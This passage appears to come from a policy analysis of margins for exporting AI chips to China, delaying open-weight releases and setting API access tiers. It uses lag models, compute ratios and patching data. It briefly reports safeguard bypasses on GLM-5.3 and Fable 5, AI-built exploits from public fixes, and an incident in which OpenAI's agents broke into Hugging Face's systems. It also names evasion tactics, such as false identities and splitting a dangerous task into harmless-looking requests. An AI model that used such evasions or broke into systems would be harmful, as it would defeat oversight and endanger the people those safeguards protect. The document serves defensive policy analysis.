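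The exception is a field where closed models have a long lead. Lambert's example is a research physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead. In such a field, a follower needs good examples to start, and only the newest models can supply them. Claude's skill as an agent was another such case early in 2026, though he expected it to stand out less within months. Keeping the newest model from distillers would then delay them mainly in new fields, and only until an older or open model could do the same work.

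## How to set the margin

A policy that keeps outsiders behind needs a number, such as 18 months or half of American shipments. In the 1990s, Goodman and colleagues derived a limit on computers from what governments could still control and what military users needed, but few of today's proposals include a similar calculation. Three simple models, for time, quantity and defense, illustrate the effects of different numbers. Their inputs are assumed, so the results are not forecasts, and no government uses the models.

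### A constant lag and a frozen limit

If the best chip doubles in speed every *T* years and foreign buyers always stay *m* years behind, then by the lag formula used earlier, the best chip is 2^(m/T) times as fast as theirs. This ratio stays the same as long as the policy and the pace of progress do, so the buyers' chips improve at the same rate as the seller's.

If the best chip doubles in speed every 15 months, which fits Epoch AI's 2026 comparison of Nvidia and Huawei, then with an 18-month lag it is 2^(18/15), or 2.3, times as fast as the best chip outsiders can get. Nvidia's B200 has almost exactly this advantage over the H200 in total processing performance (TPP).

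A frozen limit can start at the same ratio, but the gap then grows as the seller's best chip improves. The table shows how many times faster that chip is than three others. The last column assumes that the buyers' own industry stays three and a half years behind, which is roughly Huawei's lag.

| Years after the limit takes effect | Best import if the limit stays 18 months behind | Best import if the limit is frozen | Buyers' own best chip |
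|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 2.3 | 12.1 | 7.0 |

After two years the buyers can make chips as good as the ones they may import, so the frozen limit has the same effect as a ban. Their gap also stops growing at 7, because they switch to their own chips. In general, a frozen limit allows useful sales for a period equal to the difference between the two lags, here 3.5 minus 1.5, or two years. The H200 may become obsolete sooner, since its processor dates from 2022.

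A moving limit matters most if the buyers' industry improves more slowly than the seller's. If Chinese chips doubled in speed only every two years, they would improve by 41% a year and American chips by 74%. Without imports, the gap would grow from 7 times to about 20 times in five years. With an 18-month moving limit, it would stay at 2.3 times. This is why Moolenaar objects to measuring the limit from America's best chip.

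If the best chip's performance began to double every ten months, officials would have to shorten the lag from 18 months to 12 to keep the ratio at 2.3.

### How many exports change the balance

Phillips-Robins and Tan put the ratio of American to Chinese compute at roughly 10 to 1, or 100 units to 10. If exports add to China's total and take nothing from American buyers, exporting 2.5 units brings the ratio to 8 to 1 (100 to 12.5), and exporting 10 units brings it to 5 to 1 (100 to 20). If every exported chip would otherwise have gone to an American buyer, reaching those ratios takes 2.2 and 8.3 units.

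These units can be converted into numbers of chips. Feith's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. One unit is then about 200,000 H100s or H200s, which have the same processing power. China would need 500,000 more H200s to reach 8 to 1 and 2 million more to reach 5 to 1.

The United States had approved about 879,000 chips by May 2026. If all of them were H200s and all arrived, the ratio would fall to 6.9 to 1. The roughly 75,000 chips implied by Nvidia's reported sales would lower it only to 9.6 to 1. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the January rule could allow 2 million chips, and that many would lower it to 5 to 1.

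The number of older chips needed to replace one new chip depends on the task. By TPP, one B200 equals 2.3 H200s or 15 H20s. By memory bandwidth, which usually limits how fast a chip can run a model, it equals only 1.7 H200s or two H20s. Training on a large cluster can require more old chips than TPP suggests, as the earlier comparison of H800s with H100s showed.

Buyers could therefore easily get around a cap counted only in TPP. They could buy 3.3 million H20s instead of 500,000 H200s and get the same total TPP with 5.6 times the memory bandwidth. Officials could prevent this by calculating each chip's TPP and memory bandwidth as fractions of a B200's and counting the larger fraction. An H200 would then count as 0.6 of a B200 and an H20 as 0.5.

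A fixed ratio also allows more chips as the American total grows. If both countries doubled their compute in a year without any trade, 8 to 1 would permit 5 units of exports, or a million H200s, twice as many as before. China's shortfall would also double, from 87.5 units to 175. Someone who cares about the number of AI systems each country can run might accept that, but someone who fears what China could do with a given amount of compute would not.

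### How long a delay protects defenders

Suppose one developer publishes a model's weights *d* months after the ability first appears in a closed model, and another publishes a comparable open model *r* months after that first appearance. Attackers get the ability after the shorter of the two delays. If defenders need *D* months, they have enough time only if both *d* and *r* are longer than *D*. When *r* is shorter than *D*, the first developer cannot give defenders enough time by waiting, and any delay beyond *r* mainly holds back legitimate users.

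For hacking, testers have measured *r* at four to seven months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, four to five months after Claude Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete exploits on its own, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

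*D* is harder to estimate because somebody must find a flaw, somebody must write a fix and then every user must install it. Anthropic found that open-source maintainers take about two weeks to write the fix.

Installation usually takes longer. The median time to patch a vulnerability fully was 43 days in Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. Poireault (2026) reported in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that Moody's, the credit-rating company, found a median of 87 days for flaws that attackers were known to exploit and 107 for others. Moody's data end in February 2026, before Mythos Preview. Zorz (2026) reported in *EU cyber scores look healthy* that 45% of the IT service providers surveyed by the EU's cybersecurity agency took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. These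 delays also expose the customers whose systems those providers run.

Companies have reason to install patches slowly, since they often test first that a patch won't crash their systems, and many patches require downtime (Axios, *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, 2026).

*D* can also grow as AI finds more flaws. The security company Qualys supplied Verizon with more than a billion patching records. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the median time from detecting a known exploited flaw on a machine to closing it held steady at nine days. But the number of such cases grew nearly eightfold in four years, and the share still open after 28 days rose from 27% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. About 9% had no prospect of being closed soon. Qualys sells automated patching, so it has an interest in concluding that people can't keep up, but the backlog is consistent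 with Verizon's slower median.

Open-source projects show the same strain. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Anthropic's public ledger listed 37,966 findings by early November and marked 217 as fixed. It had gained nearly 12,000 findings since September but only 15 fixes. Cornelißen (2026) objects in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only what Anthropic reports to open-source projects, and omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly fix in their own products. The figures are therefore a poor measure of Project Glasswing as a whole, but they suggest that volunteers are not clearing their part of the backlog.

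### When the fix helps the attacker

Publishing a fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks in under two days. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases tested, but similar attempts on Chrome failed (Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Both browsers ship updates every week. Attackers were already quick, with 71% of exploitation starting within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec (2026), *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*).

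Delaying the release of model weights therefore helps most with fixes that users install before a comparable open model arrives. After that, attackers need days to exploit the flaw that each new fix reveals, while companies need weeks or months to install the fix. Defenders can shorten this period of exposure by keeping a fix private until it is ready to ship, as Ament and colleagues recommend. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who update slowly (Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*), but this does little if the code of the fix is already public.

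### Software and biology compared

*D* for software is about 4.3 months if defenders take a month to find a flaw with a new model, the fix takes two weeks to write, and installing it takes 87 days, Moody's median. Half the flaws would still be open by then. The table shows how much time defenders would have to spare, or be short, if a comparable open model arrived after four or seven months.

| Defense | Months needed (*D*) | Spare time if *r* is 4 | Spare time if *r* is 7 |
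|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software, at the median installation time | 4.3 | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Fixing software, at a company that takes six months to install | 7.5 | −3.5 | −0.5 |
| Stockpiling masks and screening DNA orders | About 24 | −20 | −17 |
| Developing a new vaccine and giving it to half the world | About 23 | −19 | −16 |

The vaccine figure comes from COVID-19. Drugmakers worked faster than ever before, yet about 11 months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first Western authorization, and it took about another year for half the world's people to receive a dose. The figure for masks and screening is a guess that a government could probably do both within two years. Some software belongs with the biological defenses because it may also take a long time to secure. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* reports that Anthropic has said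 securing critical infrastructure may take years.

A delay of a few months can therefore be worthwhile for ordinary software, but for biology no single developer can wait long enough to make a difference. Even seven months may be optimistic for biology, since OpenAI's gpt-oss nearly matched the best closed models on a test related to biological weapons. Defenders can gain time by starting earlier, so forecasts count toward the adaptation buffer. If *r* is six months, a defense that takes 24 months has to begin 18 months before the first closed model has the dangerous ability.

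### What to measure from

The reference point determines who can manipulate the margin. If officials measure from the supplier's best product, the supplier can make last year's chip look older by launching a slightly better one. Under ITIF's proposed waiting period, a seller could put a few chips on sale early to start the clock. If officials measure from the recipient's best product, a prototype can raise the limit on exports, which is why the SCALE Act counts only chips made in volume. Huawei might instead understate its output to keep the limit low and American chips out. If officials measure from what is public, the margin moves whenever any developer, even one that did no safety testing, publishes a stronger model.

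Some reference points are also easier to enforce than others. Bernardi and colleagues, like Toner, think that controls on relative performance may remain workable as training gets cheaper, but that controls on an absolute level of ability will not. A relative limit suits chips, where the aim is usually to stay ahead of a rival. For weights that could help someone make a pathogen, protecting people would take an absolute limit, which is the kind they expect governments to be unable to enforce.

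### Dates and conditions

A margin can change on a set date or when a condition is met. A date is easy to plan around and to check, but it arrives whether or not defenses are ready. A condition can be tied to their readiness, but someone has to judge whether it has been met.

Software companies have long combined the two. By convention, a researcher who finds a flaw publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if the patch comes sooner. The 90-day limit stops a company from stalling, and the 45 days give users time to update. The security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that the 90-day window no longer works, partly because it depends on nobody else having found the flaw (The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*). Only about 4% of the findings in Anthropic's ledger are marked as duplicates, which suggests that rediscovery may still be uncommon, though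 attackers don't report what they find. Epoch AI's result is a bigger problem for the 45-day period, because a patch can reveal the flaw long before the researcher publishes it.

A condition is weak if the party that wants to release also decides when it is met. On May 22, 2026, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had strong enough safeguards to release models like Mythos Preview to the public. It released Fable 5 on June 9. Its new safeguards may well have been ready by then, but the May statement did not define "strong enough", so outsiders could not easily tell whether the condition had been met or relaxed. Dates have a similar weakness when nobody enforces them. xAI, for example, missed its date for Grok 3.

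A condition can also switch a policy on and off too often. As Phillips-Robins and Tan describe Moolenaar's plan, chip sales would stop when the American advantage fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it rose above that. If the ratio started at exactly 10 to 1, a single shipment would lower it enough to block the next one. Officials could avoid this by setting separate thresholds, for instance stopping sales at 8 to 1 and resuming them at 9 to 1.

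A rule that combines a date with a condition also needs a default for when the date arrives and nobody knows whether the condition has been met. The default should depend on whether the supplier can undo the release. Developers should keep weights closed, since nobody can recall them once released, but they can open an API to the public with safeguards, since they can close it again the same day.

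### Who measures, and how often

Developers and chipmakers know their own products best, but they have a financial interest in where the margin is set. On the tests DeepSeek chose, V4 was about six months closer to American models than on CAISI's tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost half. A rule that let a company publish once open models had caught up on those benchmarks would therefore take effect too early, and developers could trigger it even sooner by training on them.

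Government institutes with private tests are better placed. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) rated GLM-5.2 the strongest open-weight model at hacking, and CAISI said it probably was. Rules could use these measurements to trigger a release or a restriction, but few do. The White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

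Officials have to estimate China's total compute because no institute can test it. They need figures for the chips China already has, what its factories can make, its legal imports, its smuggling and how long chips last. Phillips-Robins and Tan think the government could learn the smuggling rate and chip lifespan with some confidence by combining intelligence with industry sources. The estimates still vary widely, and the low and high figures for Huawei's 2025 output differ by 600,000 chips. If those were all 910Cs, they would equal about 455,000 H200s, which is close to the 500,000 that would move the ratio from 10 to 1 to 8 to 1.

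Frequent reviews reduce the error from a changing frontier. If chips double in speed every 15 months and officials revise a limit once a year, a ratio that starts at 2.3 reaches 4.0 just before each revision. With quarterly revisions, it would reach only 2.6. The 1990s researchers recommended a review at least every 12 months, but a whole chip generation would now pass in that time. Open models need a review at each major release because a single release can change *r* immediately.

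### Which mistake is worse

If officials allow too many chip sales, the extra chips keep working for years, but officials can approve fewer sales later and let American growth restore the ratio. If they allow too few, American companies lose revenue and Huawei may gain customers, although it cannot yet make enough chips to serve them all. At a target of 8 to 1, officials could approve 500,000 H200s if they used the low estimate of Huawei's output, but only about 45,000 if they used the high one.

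For model weights with dangerous abilities, releasing too early is usually a worse error than releasing too late, because a release cannot be undone. Clem Delangue, head of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, puts more weight on defense. His company used the open model GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, and he says that systems that stop one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, of the organization SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot, according to The Next Web. The patching data support Papadatos on speed, but Delangue's example still matters because a defender with no strong model is worse off.

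An API tier that is too strict can also hurt defenders. If the ordinary model refuses to write an exploit that a defender needs to check a repair, the defender can turn to an open model. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The refusal delays the defender but does not stop an attacker who is willing to download the same model. A tier that is too loose does more damage if an attacker gets in, but the developer can correct either error within hours.

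### A chip, a weight release and an API tier

The choices differ for chips, model weights and APIs, so one formula for all three would fit badly. The table gives one reasonable design for each.

| Choice | Chips sold to China | Weights published to everyone | API tier for vetted users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference point | The best chip China makes in volume | What attackers can already download | What the public version lets users do |
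| Unit | Ratio of total compute | Months that defenders need | Kinds of task that safeguards block |
| What changes the limit | A quota that officials revise on set dates | A published test of defenses | A date, which the developer can extend for stated reasons |
| Who measures | Commerce Department, using intelligence and industry data | A government testing institute | The developer, checked by outside testers |
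| How often | Every quarter | At each major release | Continuously |
| Worse error | Selling too many, if the aim is a lead | Publishing too early | Too loose for hacking, too strict for most other skills |
| How people might game it | Chips that score low on the measured quantity | Declaring unfinished defenses ready | False identities, or a dangerous task split into harmless-looking requests |

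For chips, Phillips-Robins and Tan's approach would limit each chip to the performance of Huawei's 910C and cap the total. An export allowance of 500,000 H200s would then be equivalent to about 660,000 chips as powerful as the 910C. Nvidia would have to design a new chip to match the 910C, since the H200 is 32% more powerful and the H20 is 80% less powerful. Officials could release the allowance a quarter at a time and stop after the first 165,000 chips if new evidence showed that Huawei was making more than they had thought.

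For weights, suppose a closed model gains a new hacking skill in January and an open developer has a comparable model ready in April. If a fix typically takes 4.3 months and rival open models usually arrive after six, the developer should wait until mid-May and then check how many users have installed the fixes. If few have, it could extend the delay into July. After that, someone else would probably have published a similar model, so waiting longer would protect few people. Z.ai used a much shorter delay, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Maintainers need about two weeks just to write a fix, so this delay left users no time to install it.

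If the new skill were biological, the May date would be far too early. But a developer that waited two years would protect people only if other open developers waited too, so an agreement among them would protect people more than a longer delay by any one company.

The margin for an API tier also depends on how long it takes someone to bypass the safeguards on the public version. Attackers then wait for a bypass or a comparable open model, whichever comes first, and the public launch date matters less. A partial bypass of Fable 5's safeguards came to light within three days of launch, about two months before GLM-5.3 came out.

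A developer could promise to widen an access tier once maintainers had fixed half the serious flaws that its vetted users reported. By May, open-source maintainers had fixed 14% of those Anthropic had reported. But the developer could also meet this target by reporting fewer flaws. An outside body could prevent this by counting the flaws that users find as well as those the developer passes on.
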